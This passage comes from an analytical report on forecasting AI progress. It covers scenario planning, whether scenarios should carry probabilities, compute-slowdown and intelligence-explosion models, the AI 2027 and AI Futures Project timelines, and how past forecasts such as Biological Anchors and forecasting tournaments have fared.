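In the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios, a single event can change compute growth partway through. A major AI incident slows growth in Diplomacy, as does an invasion of Taiwan in one ending of Arms Race. In one ending of Plateau, compute rises above its path because developers rush to build closed models to counter AI-driven cyberattacks. Such changes are closer to how trends have broken in the past, when developers' choices mattered as much as physical limits. But the more specific an event is, the less likely it is to occur as written, so planners should care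 more about the kind of shock than about its date.

### Early signs in practice

The three sets are weakest on early signs of which scenario is unfolding. The Government Office for Science asks readers to work out what they would need to measure to know which future was approaching. The Centre for Future Generations deliberately gives some scenarios the same opening years, until an event separates them, so no observation during those years could show which one had begun.

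The centre's yes-or-no questions could serve as signs because many have thresholds. For example, METR found that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, which is a step towards the threefold threshold for automated research. This doesn't settle the question, because METR measured progress on well-specified tasks and the threshold concerns the speed of the entire research process.

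The German appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI* is an online outlook that compares news and other signals with three projections of AI progress over the next 36 months. AI tools collect the signals and human experts review them. An outlook like this can be corrected faster than a printed report. The Centre for Future Generations spent eight months on its scenarios and had to revise them during that time, after strong open-weight models from China made the American lead look less secure.

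### Whether scenarios should carry probabilities

None of the three sets gives probabilities for its scenarios. The Government Office for Science puts them outside its scope. The Centre for Future Generations considered including them but wanted readers to concentrate on each possibility and the decisions that lead to it. Hobbs and colleagues think the uncertainty is too great.

In 2001, climate researchers debated whether scenarios should come with probabilities. The United Nations' climate panel had published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions without saying which were more likely. Stephen Schneider objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* that policymakers can't manage a risk without some idea of its probability, and that if the experts who wrote the scenarios didn't estimate it, users who knew less would make up their own estimates.

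Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped write the scenarios, replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*. They argued that scientists can estimate probabilities from repeated experiments, but society's future happens once and depends on choices people have yet to make. The parts of that future also depend on one another, so nobody can assign a probability to each and combine them freely. In their view, probabilities from experts would hide the uncertainty behind false precision.

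Schneider's worry applies to the OECD's four classes. Suppose a safety programme costs 100 million dollars and would prevent a billion dollars of damage if progress accelerates, but is otherwise useless. The programme is worth funding if the probability of acceleration is above 10%. An official who reads "all plausible" as equal odds gives acceleration 25% and funds the programme. Another official notices that the experts' expectations matched Slows and Continues, gives the other two classes 5% each, and decides not to fund it.

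Equal odds would also depend on how the OECD divided the possible outcomes into classes. If it had merged Stalls and Slows, the first official would have given Accelerates 33%. Counting scenarios is no better a way to set odds in the other sets, because their authors chose the scenarios for variety and relevance. Wack warned that when scenarios differ along a single dimension, managers tend to treat the middle one as the forecast. The OECD's classes differ mainly in speed, and the remark about the experts' expectations directs readers to the middle ones.

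The reply by Grübler and Nakicenovic exposes a different problem with assigning probabilities to the OECD's classes. As they stand, the classes don't cover every future, and they overlap in time. Fast progress until 2027 followed by a plateau could count as Continues, Slows or Stalls. Hobbs and colleagues would first have to define the boundaries between classes, for instance as ranges of a measured capability in mid-2030. Nine interviews with people who had little confidence in their own predictions would also be weak evidence for exact probabilities.

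Their point about choices is strongest where the reader makes the choice. A government gains little from an estimate of how likely it is to restrict AI, which is one reason to leave British policy out of a British set of scenarios. The point is weaker for choices made by foreign governments or companies, because a planner can't control those but still has to act on a guess about them. It hardly applies to technical questions, such as whether larger training runs will keep producing better models. The OECD's Slows class mixes all of these, since progress could slow because of technical limits, falling investment or policy.

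Schneider has the better argument for most planning decisions. A budget always implies odds, and they are easier to criticise when written down. But scenario writers should attach odds to narrow, well-defined questions, state them as conditional on the reader's own policy, and give ranges where they have little evidence.

Planners can also account for dependence between the parts, as the small example shows. Suppose they give a 40% chance that compute growth halves. They think AI-assisted research has a 60% chance of speeding up progress if compute growth continues, but only 30% if it halves. The probabilities are then 24% for Steady climb, 36% for Surge, 28% for Slowdown and 12% for Lean progress. Treating the two uncertainties as independent would have given Lean progress 19%. If developers then start cancelling data centres and the planners raise the chance that compute growth halves to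 70%, Slowdown rises to 49% and Surge falls to 18%.

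## Scenarios computed from models

A planner who thinks there is a 40% chance that compute growth will halve still has to work out how much more slowly AI would then improve. One way is to build the break into a quantitative model. The forecaster writes equations for how capability depends on compute and research, changes the growth rate of one input, and calculates the effect on capability. Like an extrapolation, this gives dates for milestones, but the dates apply only if the assumption holds.

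### If compute growth slows

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, calculate when AI would reach various time horizons if OpenAI's compute grew more slowly. Their first equation makes the time horizon Y depend on effective compute, the product of training compute C and algorithmic efficiency A. On a log scale, the growth rates then satisfy

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A),

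where γ, the elasticity, is the percentage by which the horizon rises for each 1% rise in effective compute. The second equation describes research:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

E is the compute that developers spend on experiments. A larger λ means that extra experiments help more, and a larger β means that new ideas get harder to find faster as algorithms improve. When E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of E. If training compute and experimental compute grow at the same rate, the equations combine into

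growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute.

From 2019 to 2025, the horizon and compute both grew at roughly constant rates, so the factor linking them must have been roughly constant too. Whitfill and colleagues assume it will stay that way. Under that assumption, halving compute growth also halves horizon growth, because training runs and experiments both grow more slowly.

The forecast requires only the past ratio of horizon growth to compute growth, not the values of γ, λ or β. Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's research compute from 2018 to 2025 using its tax filings and Epoch AI's data. They extended the estimate to 2030 using OpenAI's spending projections, as reported in the press, and assumed that compute per dollar would keep improving at its past rate. On this path, compute follows its past trend until about 2028, and then its growth slows.

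| Milestone | Success rate | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|---|
| One-week tasks | 50% | 2 years |
| One-month tasks | 50% | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks | 80% | 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown begins. If growth halves, a milestone expected one year after the break arrives one year late, and one expected three years after it arrives three years late.

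The starting point has changed since the paper came out. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 12-hour horizon in February 2026, and a working month of about 167 hours is 3.8 doublings longer. Even at the old pace of one doubling every seven months, the horizon would reach one month in spring 2028, just as the assumed slowdown begins. Most of the four-year delay would disappear, though longer tasks would still be late.

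### How far algorithms would slow too

To check that γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Developers trained the models in each family with nearly the same methods, so A is fixed and a plot of log horizon against log compute should be a straight line with slope γ. The researchers inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores. The slope was about 0.454, so ten times the compute gives about 2.8 times the horizon.

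A single slope fitted both families well, but the curves levelled off slightly at the top. This matters for the forecast because when Whitfill and colleagues let γ fall as compute grows, the delay for one-week tasks rises from two years to seven.

The elasticity, γ, also gives an estimate of algorithmic progress. Dividing the growth of the horizon by γ gives the growth of effective compute, and subtracting the growth of training compute leaves about 3.5x a year (1.265 in natural logarithms). That is close to the 3x that Ho and colleagues found in 2024, but the 95% interval runs from about 2x to 37x (0.667 to 3.614).

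The interval does not directly affect the delays in the table, because the model assumes that algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute, however fast it was before. If that assumption is wrong, the interval matters a great deal. Suppose compute growth falls from 4x to 2x a year, which is half the rate on a log scale.

| Algorithmic progress before the slowdown | Fall in horizon growth if algorithms slow with compute | Fall if algorithmic progress carries on unchanged |
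|---|---|---|
| 2x a year | 50% | 33% |
| 3.5x a year | 50% | 26% |
| 37x a year | 50% | 14% |

The same compute slowdown could therefore halve the growth of the horizon or reduce it by only a seventh. When Whitfill and colleagues included the contribution of a growing number of human researchers, the slowdown reduced growth by about 45%. Their forecasts exclude research done by AI systems themselves, and apply only until that happens on a large scale.

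### When AI does the research

The research equation can also produce an acceleration. Suppose that AI systems do all the research and the number of chips is fixed. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of E gives

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ − β).

The outcome depends on the returns to research, r = λ/β. This is roughly the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. The table assumes that λ = 1 and that the first doubling of efficiency takes six months.

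| Returns to research (r) | Each doubling takes | Time to a thousandfold gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer than the last | 12.3 years | Growth fades |
| 1 | as long as the last | 5 years | Growth stays steady |
| 1.25 | 13% less time than the last | 2.9 years | Growth runs away |

In the last row, the doublings would take 3.9 years in total, however many there were. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reserves the term "intelligence explosion" for this case, in which capabilities become infinite at a finite date. No real process reaches infinity, so a forecaster who uses the equation has to decide what would stop the growth.

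One limit is that AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r at about 0.95 for OpenAI and attributed 67% of the research input to researchers and the rest to compute. If compute is fixed, only the researchers' contribution grows as software improves, so the condition for runaway growth becomes 0.67 × r > 1, or r above about 1.5, which is well above the estimate for OpenAI.

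Even so, progress below the threshold could be fast. With these estimates, the equation implies that if compute doubled every year and AI did all the research, algorithmic progress would eventually settle at about 6x a year. If a human staff growing 1.6x a year did the research instead, it would settle at about 1.7x. Automated research could therefore make up for a large compute slowdown without causing an explosion.

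### Davidson's model

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, applies this feedback to the whole economy. Davidson estimates how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. His best guess is that the second would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first, though he finds anything from 10 to 100 million times plausible.

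If AI did none of the research, rising investment would roughly triple effective compute each year, and crossing the gap would take eight years. In a fuller simulation with more bottlenecks, it would take 12 years, or five if AI automated research and other work as it improved. When Davidson varied the inputs at random, the median was about three years, with a tenth of the runs below 0.8 years and a tenth above 12.5.

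The speed-up starts well before AI can do everything. If AI takes over half of all research tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, which at least doubles output. AI can also do far more of its half than people did, but the remaining human tasks limit how much this raises output. With Davidson's best guess for that bottleneck, automating a share x of the tasks multiplies output by between 1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)³, so automating half of them multiplies it by two to eight.

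This model can forecast a break even if no past trend has changed. If effective compute had grown at a constant rate until now, the simulation would still accelerate once AI automated enough tasks. Because automation causes the acceleration, a backtest on years with little automation can't check the part of the model that produces the break.

Davidson assumed that each doubling of cumulative spending on software research gives about 1.25 doublings of efficiency, enough for runaway growth if nothing else held research back. He based this on what he calls a shaky estimate of spending growth. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he gives a 25% chance that the transition takes less than a year. That figure assumes training fully capable AI with 2020 algorithms would take around 10^36 FLOP. If it would take 10^31 FLOP, the chance rises to 40%.

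Later models add more feedback loops. AI might design better chips as well as better algorithms, and a richer economy could pay for more research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes a simple simulation in which fully automating software research and 5% of tasks in other sectors leads to runaway growth within six years.

### How AI 2027 joined a model to a story

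AI 2027, published in April 2025, turned calculations of this kind into a single story. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had written an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel.

AI 2027 tells a story about a fictional company called OpenBrain. The story's pace is based on the team's separate forecasts of computing power, of when AI would write software better than the best human engineers, and of how much such AI would speed up research. The story also includes political events, such as the Chinese government merging its country's AI projects.

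A story based on a simulation has to choose one date from the thousands the simulation produces. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland says the story's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. The superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 in the story, but the team's timelines model gave a median of December 2028, and Lifland's own median was 2030. A reader who took the story's dates as the team's forecast would have expected the superhuman coder nearly two years before the model's median.

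### The AI Futures Project's later model

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the project's next model, which has three stages. AI first automates coding, then automates research taste (the judgement of which experiments are worth running), and finally improves itself in an intelligence explosion. The first milestone is the automated coder, defined as AI that a leading company would value more than all its human software engineers.

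The model at first dated that milestone by extrapolating METR's time horizons. But nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) therefore added AI companies' revenue and coding uplift as indicators. Uplift is how many times faster engineers work with AI, so an uplift of 1 means no gain.

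They give uplift the most weight, and a simplified version of their model needs only three numbers. If the gain, uplift minus 1, doubles every d months, then

months to automated coder = d × log2((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1)).

The first row of the table gives Kokotajlo's estimates. Each other row changes one of them, and the dates are counted from August 2026.

| Uplift now | Doubling time of the gain | Uplift needed | Automated coder arrives |
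|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | May 2028 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | November 2027 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | May 2029 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | September 2028 |

The uplift needed is hard to estimate, but changing it affects the result least. The current uplift and the doubling time matter more and ought to be easier to measure, since they describe the present, but the evidence for them is poor. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR considers too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, the figure rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, but employees may well overestimate it. The 3.5-month doubling time comes from those surveys, corrected because Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend.

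In the full model, progress in coding also speeds up the growth of effective compute, which brings the next milestone closer. The August version slowed the explosion somewhat by accounting for the time needed to train new models with the improved methods. All its forecast dates are conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible, with no government restrictions or voluntary pauses.

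### How the medians have moved

In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). The August update moved the dates only slightly earlier, and the team then estimated that AI was progressing 70% to 90% as fast as in AI 2027.

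METR's report on Anthropic changed their forecasts much more. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published five days after the report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. This is a stronger milestone than the automated coder, because a company with such an AI would rather lose all its human researchers than lose the AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. His median therefore became at least a year earlier in three months.

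The change is based on METR's central estimates that Anthropic's pace had doubled but would have been only 1.2 times the old pace without AI. These estimates imply that AI multiplied the pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. Lifland and colleagues conclude that the speed-up from AI is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

METR's range for the overall acceleration implies that AI's contribution would be a factor of 1.2 to 2.1, and the low end would be a much weaker reason to move a forecast by a year. Most of METR's best evidence is also secret. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even Cotra, who is deeply worried about the acceleration, agreed that the debate needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence".

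In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. He thinks many forecasters are only now absorbing what AI companies had been telling them for months, but that some treat a possibility as the baseline. He thinks a government needs one plan for an intelligence explosion in 2027 and another in case it takes longer.

### Objections to the story and the numbers

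Every detail added to a scenario makes it less likely to come true in full, although it can make the scenario seem more likely. If each of ten developments has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%. Lifland argues that vague claims are safer, but that working through specific hypotheses in detail can be instructive even when they are unlikely.

Writers of such stories can also set the dates too early by always picking the most likely next step. Suppose each of five stages most likely takes three months but averages six, because some stages run very long. The story then finishes in 15 months, but with a typical skewed distribution the most likely total is about 27 months. This is a reason not to read the dates literally, but it is a weaker objection to using the story to find where a plan would fail.

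Kokotajlo checks whether events are following the course of the story, estimates how much faster or slower they are moving, and shifts his forecast to match. This makes the story's details useful even if many turn out wrong. But his estimate depends on which measures he compares, as shown by its change from behind schedule in August to five months ahead in November.

The models' results depend on a few badly measured parameters. Ho and Whitfill argue that research on the returns parameter, r, has relied on flawed data and models, and they want experiments to measure it. Existing data leave r very uncertain. The compute-slowdown paper's interval for algorithmic progress is 2x to 37x a year. If experimental compute grew 4x a year and was the only research input, that interval would put r anywhere from 0.5 to 2.6. Within that range, growth could either slow down or keep accelerating.

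A single returns parameter may also be the wrong thing to measure. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* notes that the standard model implies enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, a leading researcher. The paper argues that this is implausible and separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from how efficiently it does them. If more efficient copies can't replace better judgement, efficiency gains alone may not keep the loop going.

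Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's benchmark tasks are tidier than real research. He also argues that the length of real tasks OpenAI's systems complete at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than AI 2027 or METR's trend implied. By then the AI Futures Project had stopped relying mainly on time horizons. Coding uplift is closer to real work, but the team's evidence for its growth comes largely from staff surveys, which can be biased in a different way.

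The modellers concede much of this. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a later paper that builds on Davidson's work, describes its model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation whose specific numbers deserve little trust. Kokotajlo was struck that uplift, revenue and time horizons gave him nearly the same date for the automated coder. However, he had guessed the parameters for all three, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that its authors may have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed their existing views.

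The forecasters also adjust the model's results by hand. In August, Brendan Halstead lowered the model's probability of an automated coder from 70% to 60% by January 2030, and from nearly 90% to 80% by January 2035, because he thought its forecast was too confident. Lifland also moved his dates later, partly to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model. The project publishes its model online, so readers who disagree can enter their own values and see how far the dates move.

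## What the forecasting record shows

Forecasters who adjust a model's dates by hand, as Lifland and Halstead did, can learn from past forecasts how large errors usually are and whether they tend to go in one direction. The record is long for technology costs, short for AI and very sparse for scenarios.

### Costs of 62 technologies

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) backtests six equations for forecasting technology costs. Its dataset covers the yearly costs and production of 62 technologies, from chemicals to computer hardware, over periods of 10 to 39 years.

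Under the general form of Moore's law, costs fall by a constant percentage each year, while under Wright's law they fall by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Of the equations tested, Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. An equation that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so erratically that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison.

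Errors grew steadily with the forecast horizon. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents a kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of a factor of two (3 to 12 cents). For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with an expected error of a factor of about five (0.4 to 11 cents).

How predictable a technology was mattered about ten times as much as the choice of equation. A forecaster may therefore gain more from choosing a predictable series, such as training compute, than from searching for the best equation.

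The two laws performed similarly because production grew exponentially in almost every case. If cumulative production grows at a constant rate, a fixed percentage fall in cost per year is also a fixed percentage fall per doubling of production, so the laws give the same forecasts until production growth changes. Suppose costs have fallen 10% a year while cumulative production grew 20% a year, and that growth then drops to 10%. After ten years, the cost would be 35% of its starting value under Moore's law and 58% under Wright's law.

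To predict what happens to AI if compute growth slows, a forecaster must decide whether time or effort drives progress. Forecasters of technology costs face the same choice, between Moore's law (time) and Wright's law (effort), but the cost data hardly help to settle it. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), like an earlier test, found Wright's law only slightly better. When one law missed badly, the other usually missed in the same direction by a similar amount.

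The sample also favours extrapolation. Nagy and colleagues needed at least ten unbroken years of data in the same unit, which rules out technologies that companies abandoned early. (Farmer and Lafond's sample has a similar bias.)

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues compared quantitative methods with expert opinion and other approaches. Of the nine attributes they examined, only the method and the time horizon significantly affected accuracy. Quantitative forecasts were more accurate, but a larger share of the events that experts predicted happened. Fye and colleagues conclude that expert opinion is best for predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best for predicting when.

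That conclusion needs some care. Experts may succeed more often because they predict safer events, and quantitative methods can be used only where there is already data to extend. Events came earlier than forecast about as often as they came later, so the study gives no general reason to move a technology forecast earlier or later.

### Predicting a flattening too early

Some official projections have repeatedly been wrong in the same direction. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes two cases. The United Nations kept projecting that declines in birth rates would slow, but in many countries they continued at the same pace. The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* kept projecting that yearly additions of solar power would level off, but they kept growing.

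Both organisations were right that the trend had to end eventually. Their projections had the same weakness as the economic models that Clements and Hendry studied. They pulled each series towards a long-run path, with no sign in the data that the series was approaching it. The solar case is a little less clear, since the agency presents its projections as scenarios based on governments' stated policies. They are hard to fault as conditional forecasts, but anyone who used them to plan factories or power grids would have planned for too little solar power.

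The essay's third case is the S-curve preprint on METR's time horizons, whose forecast the next models exceeded. But these examples were chosen to make a point. Processor clock speeds, by contrast, did flatten, and forecasters who extrapolated the trend were wrong by a factor of seven.

For a trend that nobody understands, Astral Codex Ten suggests a default known as Lindy's law, under which a trend is as likely as not to last as long again as it already has. In its simplest form, a trend of age a survives another s years with probability

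a / (a + s).

If AI's current trend began in 2019, it was seven years old in 2026, with a 22% chance of changing within two years and a 30% chance within three. The three-year figure falls within the 18% to 46% range obtained by counting past breaks in training compute.

The answer from Lindy's law depends on when the trend began. If reasoning models started a new trend in 2024, it was only two years old and had a 50% chance of changing within the next two. Lindy's law also doesn't give the direction of a change, so the trend could speed up as well as slow down. The law is a useful check on certainty that a trend will or won't end next year, but it can't replace knowledge of what drives the trend.

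### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's *Biological Anchors*, a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, was perhaps the most influential AI forecast of the early 2020s. It estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution, and when a developer could afford it.

Nobody could measure the compute needed to train transformative AI, so Cotra estimated it from six biological reference points. One is the computation a human brain performs from birth to adulthood. At 10^15 operations a second for a billion seconds, that is about 10^24 FLOP. Another is all the computation evolution needed to produce humans, which is vastly larger. The other four are based on the size of the brain or the genome. Cotra weighted the six and combined them into one probability distribution.

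She then projected what developers could afford. According to CeSIA's *Forecasting*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, she assumed that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years and that algorithmic efficiency would double every two to three years. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. The result was a chance of just over 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100.

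Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, from February 2026, argues that nearly all the premises of Cotra's Bio Anchors forecast held up. AI improved mainly because developers used more compute, and better methods acted roughly like a multiplier on it. Cotra was also close on spending and the price of compute, so in effect she predicted the boom in data centres. Yet by 2026 most forecasts ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and she had already moved her own median to about 2040 in 2022.

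The largest error was in algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed that efficiency would grow about 30% a year, while Epoch AI later estimated 200%, or 3x a year. From 2020 to 2025, these rates compound to gains of 3.7x and 243x, so this input made the projection of effective compute about 65 times too low.

Cotra's main source was a study of image recognition by Hernandez and Brown, who measured how much compute six models released between 2012 and 2019 needed to match AlexNet. The amount halved every 16 months, so efficiency grew 1.7x a year. She lowered the rate further because researchers can tune their methods for a narrow benchmark but not for transformative AI, which nobody has trained yet.

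The argument was sensible, but the adjustment moved her rate in the wrong direction. On a log scale, the adjustment explains about 30% of the gap between her rate and 3x, and the choice of data explains the rest. Matching AlexNet was easy by 2019, with few large gains left to find. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest something similar, since the biggest improvements in language models save little compute at small scales.

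Cotra acknowledged in the report that she had done very little research on algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other main component. Her error was in measuring the current rate of progress, so a test for structural breaks would not have caught it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, argued that Cotra's forecast had a deeper fault, because biological quantities are of little use in predicting when AI will arrive. He also pointed out that her median fitted the old joke, known as Platt's law, that human-level AI is always about 30 years away. Cotra might have questioned an input more closely if it had produced a startling date. But few studies of algorithmic progress existed in 2020, and even Hernandez and Brown's unadjusted figure would have been much too low.

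The main forecast has not yet failed, because transformative AI has not arrived and 2055 is a long way off. So far, only the forecast's inputs can be checked against what happened. Calling the date "late" means comparing it with newer forecasts, which could also be wrong.

### The report card on Davidson's model

Davidson's 2023 model added the feedback from AI research to Cotra's framework and gave a median in the early 2040s. In 2025 John Crox compared the model's inputs with Epoch AI's measurements. The interactive version had effective compute growing by about 2.5x a year, while the measured rate was more than 10x.

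| Input | Growth per year in the model | Measured growth per year | Share of the shortfall (log scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3x | 3.0x | 57% |
| Training compute | 1.9x | 3.6x | 43% |
| Effective compute | 2.5x | 10.7x | 100% |

The forecasts of spending and the price of compute were again fairly close, as Astral Codex Ten notes. The forecast of training compute was off mostly because it left out the growing length of training runs.

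Crox also lowered the effective compute required for full automation from 10^36 FLOP to 2 × 10^32 by assuming that the models of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. The table shows how the two changes affect the date of full automation.

| Version of the model | Full automation of the economy |
|---|---|
| Original inputs | about 2040 |
| Measured growth rates only | late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
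| Both changes | late 2028 |

Only the first change is based on measurements. The 2.5% is a judgement, and Crox considered anything from 1% to 10% reasonable. This choice affects the date more than the growth rates do. He also calculated three scenarios, which reach full automation in 2026 (aggressive), 2027 or 2028 (central) and 2035 (conservative). The central scenario includes a gradual slowdown in compute growth. His mean estimate was 2030.

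The corrected growth rates may also need correction. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives much higher rates for developers who follow the frontier, while other estimates are below 3x. Scoring past forecasts against today's best measurement can show that 1.3x was too low for frontier language models, but not that 3x will be right for the next five years.

### Predicting which tasks AI would learn

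Extrapolation can also go wrong because the forecaster extends the wrong thing. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) collects cases in which people expected future AI to be a better version of the AI they knew. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Frey and Osborne expected computers to take over tasks that a programmer could specify step by step. Deep learning then produced systems that do many tasks nobody can specify in that way. A 2016 table of what AI could do, by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, did not mention programming, mathematics or answering questions about a text.

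In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far the field had come towards human-level ability over the previous 20 years. At the rate they reported, human-level AI was a century or more away. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil had combined Moore's law with a guess at the brain's computing power to estimate that human-level AI would arrive in 2029.

Erdil concludes that extrapolation works well for tasks that AI can already do to some degree, and badly for tasks it can't do at all. For the second kind, he would start from the resources a human brain needs. His main target is the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 forecast that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. The calculation runs roughly as follows:

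20% of work exposed to AI × 23% of it worth automating × 18% productivity gain ≈ 0.8%.

Each figure describes the AI of the early 2020s. If the exposed share tripled and half of it became worth automating, the same formula would give 5%.

Erdil chose these cases to support an argument, so they serve as a warning but don't provide an error rate. Kurzweil's date hasn't come yet, and Acemoglu's forecast runs to the mid-2030s. Erdil's own method is also very sensitive to its assumptions. He treats the compute needed to discover a brain-like learning algorithm as equally likely to be any order of magnitude up to 10^45 FLOP. Developers may already have used 10^30 FLOP, which leaves 15 orders of magnitude. A thousandfold increase by 2030 would cover three of them, giving a 20% chance, which he halves to allow for errors in the model. With an upper limit of 10^38 FLOP instead, the chance before halving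 would be 38%.

### Forecasting panels

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, paid experienced forecasters to predict the best scores on four benchmarks by the end of June 2022.

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Best score reached |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (knowledge in 57 subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
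| Resistance to misleading images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters did well on vision and badly on language models. The best score on the MATH benchmark in 2021 was about 7%. They expected it to nearly double in a year, and it rose sevenfold. Nearly all of the rise came from one model, Minerva, which Google released in the last days of June. When scores move in jumps like this, a single date is a poor test of a forecast. If the question had closed a month earlier, the same forecast would have looked too optimistic.

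The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran a much larger tournament in 2022 with specialists and superforecasters. Superforecasters are people with excellent records on earlier questions, mostly about world affairs. Four questions about AI had resolved by mid-2025. On average, superforecasters had given the outcomes that occurred a probability of 9.7%, and AI specialists had given them 24.6%. In one of these outcomes, AI systems achieved a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%.

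Both groups underestimated how fast progress would be, and a strong record in other subjects did not help. The two groups were about equally accurate across all the tournament's near-term questions, so the results don't show that specialists are generally better forecasters.

The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, surveys experts repeatedly and published its first results in November 2025. In 2026 the institute concluded that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress. The panel also forecast METR's time horizon for the end of 2026. In May, METR reported a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, so any forecast below 16 hours was already too low with more than seven months left in the year. Higher forecasts may never be scored properly, because METR's tasks can't reliably measure time horizons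 that long.

Moving every expert forecast of AI earlier would have worked for benchmarks since 2021, but that correction extrapolates from past errors, and experts also adjust for those errors. The correction is much less justified for questions about jobs or economic growth, because faster progress in the models needn't lead to equally fast adoption.

### Checking the stories

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year scenario covering 2022 to 2026. It is among the most accurate AI scenarios so far. He anticipated the popularity of chatbots, training runs costing 100 million dollars, American limits on chip exports, and models that reason in writing before they answer.

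Kokotajlo underestimated some developments and overestimated others. In his story, AI first plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts in 2025, but Meta's Cicero was already beating most human players in late 2022. He expected AI-driven propaganda and censorship to divide the internet into separate political territories, which has not happened to anything like the extent he described.

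Such a list is hard to score. Kokotajlo gave no probability for each event, so a reader can't tell a confident claim from a guess, and different graders will divide the same paragraph into different numbers of predictions. The story is also famous partly because its predictions held up well, and nobody has collected the other detailed AI stories from 2021 to see how many failed.

AI 2027 is easier to grade because it attaches numbers to many events. A grader can compare how far a measure moved with how far AI 2027 predicted it would move. If AI 2027 predicted that a quantity would double three times in a year and it doubled twice, progress was 67% of the predicted pace. The AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 this way and found that AI had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace. By August 2026 it had raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%.

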